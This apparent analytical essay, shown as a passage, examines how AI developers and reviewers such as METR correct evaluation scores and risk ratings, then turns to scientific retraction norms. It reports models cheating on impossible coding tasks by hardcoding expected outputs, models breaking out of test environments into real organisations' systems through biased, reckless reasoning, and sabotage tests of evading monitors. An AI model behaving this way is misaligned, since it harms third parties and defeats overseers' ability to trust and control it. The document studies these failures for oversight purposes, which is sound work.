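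The old program's errors affected the models unequally, so Anthropic couldn't have corrected its older BrowseComp scores by subtracting the same amount from each. Working alone, Sonnet 4.6 lost three times as many answers as Opus 4.6, which widened the gap between them from 9.25 points to 9.72.

BrowseComp measures capability, so none of these changes shows that a model was more or less likely to do harm.

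### A corrected safety figure with its old conclusion

Anthropic made a much larger correction to a test of whether models cheat. In "Claude Code Impossible Tasks", a model works in Anthropic's coding tool on tasks that it can't complete honestly, for instance because a test has a bug. In one task, the test expects 0.152621 for an integral whose value is about 0.8427. The model can report the problem or cheat by writing code that returns the expected number. A classifier counts how often the model cheats.

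Anthropic ran the tasks once with minimal instructions and once with a prompt that asked for a general solution and told the model to report impossible tasks. These are the cheating rates that Anthropic published in May 2025 in the card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and the rates in the revised card:

| Model | Minimal instructions, May | Minimal instructions, revised | Anti-cheating prompt, May | Anti-cheating prompt, revised |
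|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 47% | 51% | 5% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 45% | 51% | 10% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 78% | 78% | 80% | 80% |

With the prompt, Opus 4 cheated almost four times as often as Anthropic had first reported. The correct values first appeared in Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025), which accompanied Claude Opus 4.1 in August. Anthropic added them to the Claude 4 card four weeks later, on 2 September. In the meantime, Anthropic had two official figures for the same model on the same test, and readers of the main card had no reason to look for the other one.

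Anthropic explained in a footnote that the small changes under minimal instructions came from a larger sample and that the 5% figure was an error, which it didn't describe. It also listed Sonnet 4's change from 10% to 7% as a correction, but didn't make clear whether the same error or the larger sample caused it.

The new values reverse one of the card's conclusions. Anthropic had written that Opus 4 did best with the anti-cheating prompt and might be easier to steer than Sonnet 4, because the prompt reduced cheating by more than nine times for Opus 4 and by 4.5 times for Sonnet 4. The corrected rates give reductions of 2.7 times for Opus 4 and 7.3 times for Sonnet 4. But the revised card still has the old caption directly under the new numbers, including the old multiples and the claim that Opus 4 did best.

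A summary figure in the revised card is also out of date. Anthropic still reports there that Opus 4 cheated 67% less than Sonnet 3.7 on average across its tests. The average of the six cheating rates in the original table gives a reduction of about 68%, but the corrected rates give about 61%.

The correction probably wouldn't have changed the release decision, because Anthropic chose the level of protection for Opus 4 based on tests related to weapons, hacking and autonomy. It could have mattered to a customer choosing a model for unsupervised coding. With the anti-cheating prompt, Opus 4 did better than Sonnet 4 in the May figures but worse in the corrected ones.

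Anthropic also disclosed in the addendum that the Claude 4 card had shown wrong scores on two criteria of the test in which a model designs DNA fragments to get past suppliers' screening. The addendum's chart corrects the scores for every model, but the Claude 4 card's changelog doesn't list the correction. A caption in that card still attributes a drop in the newer models' scores on one of these criteria to their different approach to molecular biology, so readers can't tell whether the drop was real. The broader finding, that no model could reliably complete the whole task, appears to hold either way.

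The addendum also clearly labels one result as superseded. In May, Opus 4 had given harmless responses to 98.43% of harmful requests. Anthropic then added policy areas, replaced some prompts and ran a shorter test in English only. On the new version, Opus 4 scored 97.27% and Opus 4.1 scored 98.76%. Comparing Opus 4.1 with the May figure would have shown almost no improvement, but on the new test its failure rate was less than half that of Opus 4.

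Other scores for Opus 4 changed slightly between the two documents without comment. The score on one long virology task went from 0.83 to 0.84, and the score on a set of creative biology questions went from 0.45 to 0.47. Chance or repeat runs could easily explain such small changes, and neither change affects a conclusion, but readers have to guess why the scores changed.

### A fault that Anthropic reported privately

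Anthropic also told an outside reviewer about a fault in SHADE-Arena, a sabotage test, before any correction appeared in the public changelog. The test measures whether a model can complete a suspicious side task during ordinary work without a monitor noticing. Anthropic had found Opus 4.6 significantly better at this than earlier models, and described the score as roughly the most the model could achieve.

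METR was then reviewing Anthropic's report on the sabotage risk from Opus 4.6, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of its questions. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic said in private correspondence that its SHADE-Arena experiments had methodological problems and that Opus 4.6 probably performs worse than reported. The review covers a version of the report from 3 March. The system card's changelog of 6 March corrected BrowseComp by fractions of a point but has no entry for SHADE-Arena.

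The news made METR slightly less worried about the model's ability to commit sabotage, and slightly more inclined to expect undetected faults in the report's other experiments. Although the published score may be too high, it may also understate the model's full ability, because METR thought that extra training could raise it.

Anthropic may not have known the right value yet, but it could still have published an expression of concern.

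An inflated score for a dangerous ability can make people less careful with the next model, even if it makes them more careful with the one tested. Suppose Opus 4.6's published score were 18% and its true score 12%. A later model that scored 16% on a repaired test would look less capable of sabotage than Opus 4.6, when it was more capable.

In the Sonnet 4.6 card, Anthropic had already argued that its assessment of Opus 4.6 mostly carried over to Sonnet 4.6, partly because Sonnet 4.6 did worse than Opus 4.6 on the most sabotage-related capability test Anthropic ran. If that test was SHADE-Arena, an inflated score for Opus 4.6 would weaken the argument, unless the same faults had also inflated Sonnet 4.6's score.

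### Logged and unlogged changes at OpenAI

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also has a dated change log. On 22 September 2026, OpenAI revised Astra's results on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, because it had misconfigured the earlier runs. Anthropic's BrowseComp entries give both the old and new values, but this entry gives neither, so a reader needs an older copy of the card to find out how large the mistake was.

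Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had rewritten a section on how often Astra reasons about the way it will be graded or monitored. The revision clarified that the test counts this reasoning only when the model puts it into words, and distinguished it from cases where the model acts on the reasoning in a way that undermines the test. OpenAI also removed a chart comparing the metrics, "to reduce confusion". Because the removal is logged, people who had relied on the chart can at least see that it was deliberate.

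OpenAI updated some of its alignment tests on 22 September. It added a note to the main part of the system card and put Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix, so readers can see how the update affected Astra's scores.

OpenAI relies on general warnings for comparisons with older models. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI says that its comparison values come from recent snapshots and may differ slightly from the values in earlier cards. In the Astra card, OpenAI adds that its policies, graders and datasets change over time, so scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable. These warnings are accurate and discourage careless comparisons. But if two cards give different scores for GPT-5.6 Sol, a reader can't tell whether the model changed, the test changed or OpenAI fixed a mistake.

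OpenAI publishes separate documents for some new versions of its models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an update from August, distinguishes "July" and "August" versions of GPT-5.6 Sol because customers were using both at once in different products. The company's *Deployment safety* page lists later addenda, including one for GPT-6 Luna with the date 29 October 2026 in its title. A smaller change may need only a sentence in the card, as when OpenAI (2026) noted in the GPT-5.5 card that it had added information about safeguards on 24 April.

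OpenAI was less careful with Astra's launch post, which probably had more readers than the card. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) compares Internet Archive snapshots of the post. OpenAI published it shortly after 2 p.m. on 3 September, withdrew it, and put it back later that afternoon with different numbers. The company told Forlini that the withdrawal was unrelated to the benchmark figures but that it couldn't disclose the reason.

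| Figure in the launch post | First snapshot | About 5:20 p.m. | Next day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate, Astra | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| Hallucination rate, GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics), Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics), GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |

For several hours, the published hallucination rate for Astra was less than half of what it was before and after. The rates for Astra and Sol fell together and later returned to their original values, which suggests that OpenAI briefly used results from a different setting or grader for both models, rather than improving Astra's number alone.

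Some of the edits raised other models' scores, which made Astra look worse by comparison. Sol's score on OpenAI's version of ExploitBench, a hacking test, rose from 5.5% to 11.5%. OpenAI was considering going back to the lower score because the higher one came from a reasoning level that customers couldn't buy. Two Anthropic models also gained one to two points on a health test.

OpenAI told Forlini that the fixes were meant to give its best estimate of how the available models perform. It also said that most results can shift by a few percentage points depending on the exact snapshot, scaffold and run. That is a fair explanation for a score in the middle of the scale, but two points is nearly half of a 4.2% rate.

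The card did little to help readers judge that change. Anka Reuel, whose team analysed missing test settings in *Evaluation Cards*, and Mike Hardy, another Stanford researcher, told Forlini that the card had "barely any details" about the hallucination test and didn't give the number of items. On a test with 500 items, the difference between 4.2% and 2% would be 11 answers, and on one with 50,000 it would be 1,100. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads research on benchmarks at the data company Snorkel AI, wasn't surprised that scores had shifted around a launch. Chen would like companies to report what changed in the assessment whenever they revise a number.

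OpenAI had also raised Astra's score on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-3 before publication, from 98.6% in a draft sent to journalists to 99.99% in the live post. The organisation behind the test measured 99.9% with a powerful scaffold and 63% with its standard one, a far larger difference than the edit made.

If a company publishes a score from the wrong model snapshot and never edits it, every saved copy of the page will contain the same number, so comparing copies won't reveal the problem. In 2025, Meta denied reports that it had published benchmark results from an internal version of Llama 4 instead of the version it released. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later admitted that the company had "fudged" the results.

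### Old copies and outside trackers

Anthropic gives each version of a system card its own web address. Readers can still find the original Opus 4.6 card, the 10 February update (Anthropic, 2026) and the 6 March version, and can check the changelog against them. In the account of how Anthropic chose the safety level for Opus 4.6, every wording change between the original and the March version matches a changelog entry.

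The drawback is that old links still lead to old figures. The Opus 4.1 addendum, the first document with the corrected cheating rates, links to a copy of the Claude 4 card that still has the wrong ones. The original Opus 4.6 file has no changelog either, so readers who follow an old link to it can't tell from the file that Anthropic later corrected it.

Outside trackers let readers find changes that a company did not announce. ConductAtlas is a commercial service that saves copies of companies' policies and other documents, records a hash and a capture time for each copy, and shows the differences between copies. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic — Claude Sonnet 5 System Card* (2026) compares copies from 8 and 14 July. The later copy has a new changelog with an entry for 10 July. The entry concerns the BrowseComp section and includes instructions for reproducing the test through Anthropic's public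 API. The capture times support that date, because the page must have changed between 8 and 14 July.

Important changes can also be hard to find in such a comparison. ConductAtlas counted 251 modified sentences, but most of the edits it described concerned spacing, punctuation and page numbers. It rated the update low in severity and saw no apparent change to the safety findings. To verify that, a reader would have to search the modified sentences for altered scores. Trackers could make this easier by extracting the tables and comparing the numbers separately.

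A tracker can also monitor the wrong page. In September 2026, ConductAtlas (2026) logged a change to OpenAI's "GPT-5 System Card" after comparing copies from 2 and 5 September. The copies were of the web page that introduces the card, and the change was to a set of links to other safety resources. If OpenAI altered a figure in the card itself but left the introductory page alone, this tracker would record no change.

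## Searching past evaluations again and revising risk conclusions

Some problems with evaluation results go unnoticed because nobody has read the stored transcripts closely, so a company has to go back and search them before it can correct the results. Anthropic searched the transcripts of its cybersecurity tests in the summer of 2026. It later changed its account of what had gone wrong, and the incidents it found led it to raise a risk rating.

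### The search and the incident it missed

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from a sealed test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own cybersecurity tests for similar incidents. In these tests, a model has to find a hidden piece of information on a simulated network.

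Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) followed on 30 July. Staff had searched 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet and found three incidents, covering six runs, in which a model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. The models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an unreleased research model. The two organisations Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed anything, so the incidents might never have been discovered without the stored transcripts.

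In its July account, Anthropic mostly blamed the test setup. It had told the models they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm that built the tests. Anthropic considered this closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure (a fault in the model's own aims or judgement). It thought the models had mistaken real systems for part of the exercise, which was arguably reasonable given what they had been told. Anthropic was also somewhat encouraged that the research model, the newest of the three, stopped when it realised its target was real.

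The list of 141,006 runs was incomplete. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR to examine, Anthropic staff found another set of runs with internet access. The AI agent Anthropic had relied on for the July search had missed this set. The set contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early snapshot of Opus 4.6.

Anthropic then ran a much broader search, described in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September. The search covered about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, for signs of internet access such as public network addresses, and a Claude model then reviewed them. The search found the same four incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

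### Why the diagnosis changed

Anthropic's view of the cause had started to shift by the end of August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) still described an operational failure but added two alignment problems, which the September assessment covers in detail. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify carrying on. The other is recklessness, in which it keeps pursuing its task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic still thinks the incidents would not have happened if the tests had been properly isolated, but it no longer thinks the faulty setup explains the models' behaviour.

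In July, Anthropic had put too much trust in the reasons the models gave for their actions. Reading the same transcripts more carefully helped, but a transcript contains only the reasons the model wrote down. Researchers tested those reasons by restarting the models partway through the incidents and changing the evidence the models saw. They also examined the models' internal activity, which gave weaker evidence.

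Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. When the researchers made it clearer that the surroundings were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7, by contrast, had recognised that its target was real but assumed that the target was part of the exercise. It went ahead much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

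The re-runs also undercut the encouraging result from July. The research model had stopped by itself in the original run, but it continued in most of the re-runs. Anthropic now thinks the original outcome may have been lucky. It had already warned in July that three isolated incidents couldn't support a firm comparison between older and newer models.

In the September assessment, Anthropic states what it had claimed in July and why it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed. That amounts to a retraction of the diagnosis, although Anthropic doesn't use the word. Anthropic was slower to update the July post. One copy still has the original diagnosis even though it lists the 31 August post among its related articles, and its only correction notice concerns the name of an evaluation.

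A re-audit can also introduce new mistakes. The day after publishing the September assessment, Anthropic corrected two details in it. One was how long a harmful file had been publicly available, which Anthropic changed from about 90 minutes to less than an hour. The July account's figure of roughly one hour was closer to the corrected figure than the September assessment's original 90 minutes.

Anthropic has not yet studied the January incident as deeply as the others. It has signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

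### What a search of transcripts can prove

The July search missed the January incident because it wasn't among the 141,006 runs staff checked, so checking them more carefully would not have helped. Searching the 481 million transcripts makes that kind of mistake much less likely, but a two-stage search can still miss incidents at either stage. If the first stage catches 95% of bad transcripts and the second recognises 90% of those, the whole search catches 85.5%.

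About 472 million transcripts never reached the second stage. Reviewers can check the first stage by reading a random sample of what it left out. As an illustration, suppose they read 3,000 of these transcripts and find nothing bad. If a share p of all the unflagged transcripts were bad, the chance of a clean sample would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

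p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001

The reviewers could then say with 95% confidence that no more than about 0.1% of the unflagged transcripts were bad. But 0.1% of 472 million is 472,000 transcripts, and a single one could contain a serious incident. To lower that bound to one in a million, they would have to read about three million transcripts, and up to 472 bad ones could still remain. If only one transcript were bad, they would have to read 95% of the unflagged transcripts to have a 95% chance of finding it.

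A sample is more useful if the reviewers take it from the transcripts where an incident is most likely. All four known incidents came from tests by the same outside firm. If 20,000 of the unflagged transcripts came from similar tests, and the reviewers found no incidents in a sample of 3,000 of them, they could estimate that at most about 18 of the 20,000 contain one. They would learn nothing about the other 472 million, so they would need a good reason to worry less about those.

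Finding the four known incidents again is reassuring but weak evidence that the search works. A search with a 47% chance of catching each incident would catch all four about 5% of the time. The known incidents may also be easier to find than unknown ones, because earlier searches already found them. A stronger test would be to plant a few hundred altered transcripts with known incidents among those being searched and count how many the search flags.

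The second stage also depends on a judge, which can be misled by the material it reads. Anthropic tried one of its existing monitors on the Mythos 5 incident. When the monitor could see the model's reasoning, it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because it concluded from the reasoning that everything was simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. The large search used a different tool and did find the incident, but this result is a good reason to have the second stage read each transcript both with and without the model's reasoning.

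Even a perfect search of past evaluations can find only what happened in them. Anthropic's records showed the behaviour in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately given the model internet access. The rate in Anthropic's records was probably so low partly because few runs put a model in a position to do this kind of harm.

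Anthropic also built simulated versions of the July incidents to measure how its models would behave in the same situation. In one simulation, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic thinks these rates are higher than a fixed test would produce, because the program running the simulation tries to provoke bad behaviour. Models that believed they were in a simulation were also correct this time. The rates are therefore more useful for comparing models than for predicting behaviour in ordinary use, and Anthropic is cautious even about the exact order of the models.

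The Next Web points out in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* that few developers could afford a search on this scale. It also notes that legal duties to report an incident start only when the company knows about it. A company that never searches its old transcripts may therefore have no duty to report the incidents in them.

### How a changed result reaches a risk rating

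Anthropic's risk reports connect test results to a rating through chains of claims. A claim is load-bearing if the conclusion would not hold without it. In its report on the sabotage risk from Opus 4.6, Anthropic listed load-bearing claims that determine whether the assessment also applies to later models. METR wanted it to add the claim that no other major AI developer uses a Claude model at scale. A developer that did might have weaker safeguards, which would give the model more opportunities for sabotage.

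In the February risk report, Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage as "very low but not negligible". It based this rating on four main claims about Opus 4.6: the model's training was unlikely to give it dangerous goals, Anthropic's alignment assessment had found no sign of such goals, the model was very unlikely to be able to hide them from the assessment, and it was too limited to get past the safeguards and carry out ambitious harmful plans.

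To see how a corrected test score affects the risk rating, a reader has to find the claim that depends on the score and work out whether the correction strengthens or weakens it. For example, the faults in SHADE-Arena probably made Opus 4.6 look better at undetected sabotage than it was. A lower score would strengthen the claim that the model couldn't hide dangerous goals, and therefore the low risk rating.

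The January incident, by contrast, weakens confidence in the alignment assessment, which was supposed to reveal how the model might misbehave. The incident happened before Anthropic published the February report, which focused on the same model, but Anthropic didn't find it until August. In March, METR had made the assessment its main criticism and suspected that Opus 4.6 had other bad behaviours that nobody had detected. The incident doesn't refute any of the four claims. It involved an early snapshot without the usual safeguards, and Anthropic found no evidence in any of the incidents of goals beyond the assigned task.

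METR also wrote in March that its confidence in the low rating was partly based on Opus 4.6 having been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That statement was accurate, since the January incident happened in a test rather than in public use. But neither METR nor Anthropic could take the incident into account, because no one had yet discovered it in Anthropic's files.

Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August and raised the rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low". The two ratings are not directly comparable, because the August report covers newer and more capable models and the argument behind the rating grew from four main claims to eight. Anthropic attributed the change to the recent disclosures about models in cybersecurity tests. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic added that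 its arguments probably still supported "very low", but that it had raised the rating to reflect uncertainty.

The rating therefore changed even though Anthropic had not rejected any of the claims supporting it. This was reasonable because the tests behind the argument had failed to predict the incidents, which is a reason to trust the whole argument less, even if nobody can say which part is wrong. But readers can't use the list of claims to work out what would change the rating next time. The revised diagnosis came almost four weeks after the report, and it makes known misalignment look more serious than the July account did. Anthropic wrote in September that the incidents had changed its view of how severe the consequences could be, but the rating for later models stayed at "low".

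Anthropic gave Mythos 5 access to internal messages and documents and asked it to check its draft risk report for omissions and misleading statements. The model's review, which Anthropic published, describes the August decision to raise the rating as "genuinely contested", with senior people on both sides. It also points out that Anthropic's method for keeping certain data out of training had repeatedly failed, so some evaluations had leaked into the training data. This can undermine any claim that rests on those evaluations. Anthropic accepted the criticisms but published the report without expanding on them. A model's review of its own developer's risk report isn't independent evidence, but this one gave readers information they would not otherwise have had.

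Sometimes a company measures a result correctly but gives it too little weight. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with and one without extra tasks that rewarded the model for accepting a legitimate obstacle instead of working around it. The version without those tasks did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Staff also found that version more usable, so Anthropic chose it. In September, Anthropic called removing the tasks a mistake that had probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment. Although the tests could not confirm a difference between the two versions, the difference could still have been large enough to matter.

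### Eleven months without biological filters

Anthropic also changed a rating that it had already published. In May 2025, it first released models with filters meant to block requests for help with biological weapons. From then until April 2026, the filters did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. The Next Web reports that an internal setting had turned off both the blocking and the logging, so reviewers had no record of the problem.

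In February, Anthropic rated the risk that its models would help someone make a known type of chemical or biological weapon as "very low but not negligible". It now thinks the rating should have been "low", because the original assessment overlooked these platforms. This change corrects the February rating itself, whereas the new misalignment rating replaced one for older models.

To find out whether anyone had exploited the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people sent during the affected period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from contractors whose job was to try to get harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 from the contractors. They found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses.

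The 378 flagged conversations deserved a closer look. Anthropic acknowledges that someone with bad intentions could probably have got a job testing its models, and harmful requests from that person would have looked like ordinary work. Finding no problems in a random sample of 30 is compatible with problems in up to 34 of the 378, or about 9%, by the same reasoning as in the illustration above. Staff could have read the other 348 in a few days. They would also have needed to check for cases that Sonnet 5 had missed, for example by reading some of the unflagged conversations.

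Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. It still raised the rating, and it wrote that the discovery made it more likely that similar problems exist. That seems right, because the February rating assumed that the filters covered the traffic that mattered, and nobody had checked this. Better scores on tests of the filters would not have revealed the problem, because the filters were not running.

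A threshold can also change between reports. Anthropic's threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" dangerous groups. In February, Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 could not yet give well-resourced groups that kind of help. In August, the threshold covered only AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic reported that its models might significantly help dangerous groups but did not meet the new threshold. Anthropic placed its models below the threshold both times, so someone who compared only the verdicts would miss that the models' abilities had grown and the threshold had changed.

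### One review for each version

METR reviews parts of Anthropic's risk reports, and Anthropic sometimes revises a report in response. When METR then updates its review, it publishes both the original and the updated version. If it published only the update, readers would see a milder review of a better report and would not know what the criticism had achieved.

It did this first with the sabotage report on Opus 4.6. METR received the report on 11 February 2026 and sent Anthropic a draft review two weeks later. Anthropic sent back a revised report on 3 March, and METR published reviews of both versions on 12 March. METR (2026) recommends reading the review of the February version because it covers the report as METR first received it.

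METR grades its objections by severity. A *minor issue* is very unlikely to change the report's key conclusion. A *significant issue* creates meaningful uncertainty about a claim, though METR doesn't think it affects the key conclusion. A *critical issue* probably affects the key conclusion. METR found no critical issues in either version.

The March review drops two significant issues, six minor ones and one that private correspondence had already resolved. One significant issue concerned the claim that training was unlikely to give the model dangerous goals. Anthropic had focused on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks, and METR objected that dangerous goals could also come from other stages of training. After the revision, METR moved from "mostly agree" to "agree" on this claim. The other significant issue was that METR wanted Anthropic to give a testable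 description of the abilities a model would need to commit sabotage. METR still concluded that the overall risk was very low but not negligible.

An appendix lists the removed issues in full. METR also mentions that it edited a few of the remaining issues, but readers have to compare the two reviews to find some of these smaller changes. For example, in the February review, METR wrote that the changes in scale and training between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 were too significant for the older model's good behaviour to offer much assurance about the newer one. In the March review, METR wrote that they were only "plausibly" that significant.

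Anthropic had the right to veto both reviews but didn't use it, and the only redaction reworded one minor issue to reveal less about how the model had changed. METR could tell the public throughout that it was working on a review, so people would probably have noticed a veto. But a reviewer who needs the company's permission to publish may still hold back, and readers can't measure how much. METR said it wanted future agreements to cover only redactions.

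### The survey of 16 employees

METR next reviewed Anthropic's February claim that there was very little risk from models automating scientific research. Most of the relevant tests had become too easy for Opus 4.6, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey asking 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Anthropic reported that none of them believed it could.

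Five of the 16 first gave a different answer. Three thought the model would likely reach the threshold, and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Anthropic later told METR that one of them had never directly answered the question. METR proposed more accurate wording in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), stating that one participant had not directly answered and the other 15 put the chance below 50% after the follow-up.

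METR classed the miscount as a significant issue, even though it affected only one answer. The survey was the main evidence for the rating, and a missing answer cannot be counted as a "no". METR had also repeated the mistake in both of its reviews of the sabotage report, writing that all five people changed their answers while criticising Anthropic for overstating the survey result.

The correct count does not make the survey much stronger. The lowest answer was "unlikely", which covered any chance below 50%. If all 16 employees had privately put the chance at 40%, the result would still have been that nobody thought the model met the threshold. The survey also stated that employees' answers would help rule a higher risk level in or out, and the label on the key table referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see" within three months. METR thought this framing could have led some employees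 to understate what the model could do.

Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers suggested danger. If one of the other 11 had also misunderstood the question, nobody would have found out. The same problem arises when a tester re-grades only the answers that count against a model, because every correction then moves the score in the same direction. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had strongly pressured the five employees, but it received only summaries of the conversations.

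METR concluded that the evidence in Anthropic's report was inadequate and that, on that evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed with the rating. It still agreed that the risk was very low, because evidence not in the original report, from its own tests and months of public use, had given no sign that Opus 4.6 could automate research.

Here too, METR (2026) wrote two reviews, released them together in May, and again recommended the original. This time Anthropic had not yet revised its report, and the second review covered the changes METR expected it to make. In that review, METR did not criticize how Anthropic presented the evidence, because it assumed Anthropic would fix the survey result. A reader who saw only the second review could think Anthropic had already corrected that result. METR promised a further review if the published changes differed from those it expected in a way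 that mattered.

### What METR could not confirm

The claims in the August report were harder for METR to check. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed its misalignment section for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they describe as relatively lightweight. They used only the internal version of the report, so they could not check the claims against Anthropic's transcripts or other records. Anthropic again had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions.

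Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They did not think the safeguards or alignment training would have been enough to justify the rating. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that the assessment methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also gave them the impression that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

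This makes the "low" rating fragile. If it rests mainly on what the models can't do, it will need to be reviewed whenever a more capable model arrives, even if nobody finds a fault in an old test. Scores that understate what a model can do would also weaken the case for the rating more than errors in the alignment tests would.

METR had much more access for its next review, which covered the August section on automated research. It received a private version of the report and a large amount of unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR and Anthropic could agree on the risk and still differ on the threshold, because crossing it does not in itself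 mean that the risk is high.

More access came with more redactions. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. In the accompanying *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other AI developers move faster. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

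The reviewers had seen little of the underlying evidence in October, although readers could see their whole review. METR had seen much more of the evidence in November, but readers could not examine most of what had persuaded it. If some of the redacted evidence later turns out to be wrong, METR and Anthropic may be the only ones able to tell which conclusions depended on it.

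## How science labels and spreads corrections

METR can criticise a company's risk report, but only the company can correct or withdraw it. Scientific journals give that power to an editor, who normally had no part in the research. Many editors follow guidelines from the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), a membership body for journals and publishers. In September 2025, COPE revised its retraction guidelines and issued separate guidance on expressions of concern.

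### What each notice is for

COPE's *Retraction guidelines* (2025) advise editors to retract an article when its content or data are so flawed that readers can't rely on the findings. The cause may be fraud or an honest mistake, because retraction is meant to correct the literature, not to punish authors. Researchers who build on a wrong measurement lose the same amount of work whether the error was deliberate or accidental. The previous version (2019) already gave miscalculation as an example of a major error.

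The first three rows below follow COPE's tests, as summarised in Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines and Issues Guidance*. The last row comes from *Corrections and Version Control* by the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE).

| What the editor has found | Notice |
|---|---|
| A small error that leaves the conclusions standing, with no misconduct | Correction |
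| A credible concern, but too little evidence to settle it | Expression of concern |
| Clear evidence that the findings are unreliable, or of misconduct | Retraction |
| An honest error that greatly changes the results or conclusions, in a study that otherwise seems valid | Retraction with republication |

The last option is also called "retract and replace". The authors fix the mistake, the revised paper goes through review again, and the journal publishes it with an explanation of what changed. ICMJE gives a misclassification and a miscalculation as examples, which are the kinds of error that a faulty grader or analysis program produces.

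ICMJE also addresses coding mistakes that cause errors in numbers throughout a paper. If the conclusions still hold, the journal should publish a correction, however many numbers change. By that test, Anthropic's BrowseComp changes were ordinary corrections. The change in Claude Opus 4's cheating rate was more serious because it reversed one of the system card's conclusions.

According to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*, COPE recommends an expression of concern when a credible concern will take "some time (eg several months)" to resolve. The editor may then correct the article, retract it, or decide that it needs no change. If the evidence never becomes clear, the expression of concern can remain permanently.

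The Scholarly Kitchen's *New Guidance from COPE* (2026) quotes the current advice that an editor who is confident an article is unreliable should retract it without waiting for the authors' university to finish investigating whether anyone is to blame.

COPE sets no deadline for publishing a notice and asks only that it appear "as soon as possible". Andrew Grey, a researcher at the University of Auckland who has exposed many faulty papers, told Retraction Watch that this is too vague. Grey wants the notice published within a few weeks of the decision, which can now take many months. COPE's chair, Nancy Chescheir, replied that the time needed to reach a decision varies too widely for a fixed limit. This doesn't address Grey's proposal, because the limit would start only after the decision.

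COPE isn't a regulator, and journals sometimes apply a narrower test for retraction than its guidelines do. Retraction Watch reported that a JAMA journal refused an author's request to retract a paper on oxycodone, citing a lack of "falsification". Under COPE's guidelines, that alone would not justify keeping a paper.

### A reversed sign in protein crystallography

Geoffrey Chang's laboratory at the Scripps Research Institute worked out the structures of MsbA and EmrE, two proteins that carry substances across cell membranes. Such proteins help bacteria and cancers resist drugs. The researchers used X-ray crystallography, which calculates the arrangement of atoms in a crystal from how it scatters X-rays.

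The scattered beams come in pairs, and small differences within each pair help locate the atoms. When a program in Chang's laboratory converted the data, it swapped the two members of every pair. This reversed the sign of every difference and produced a mirror image of the true map. The researchers then fitted a protein with normal geometry into the mirrored map and connected parts of the chain in the wrong order, so nearly every atom was in the wrong place.

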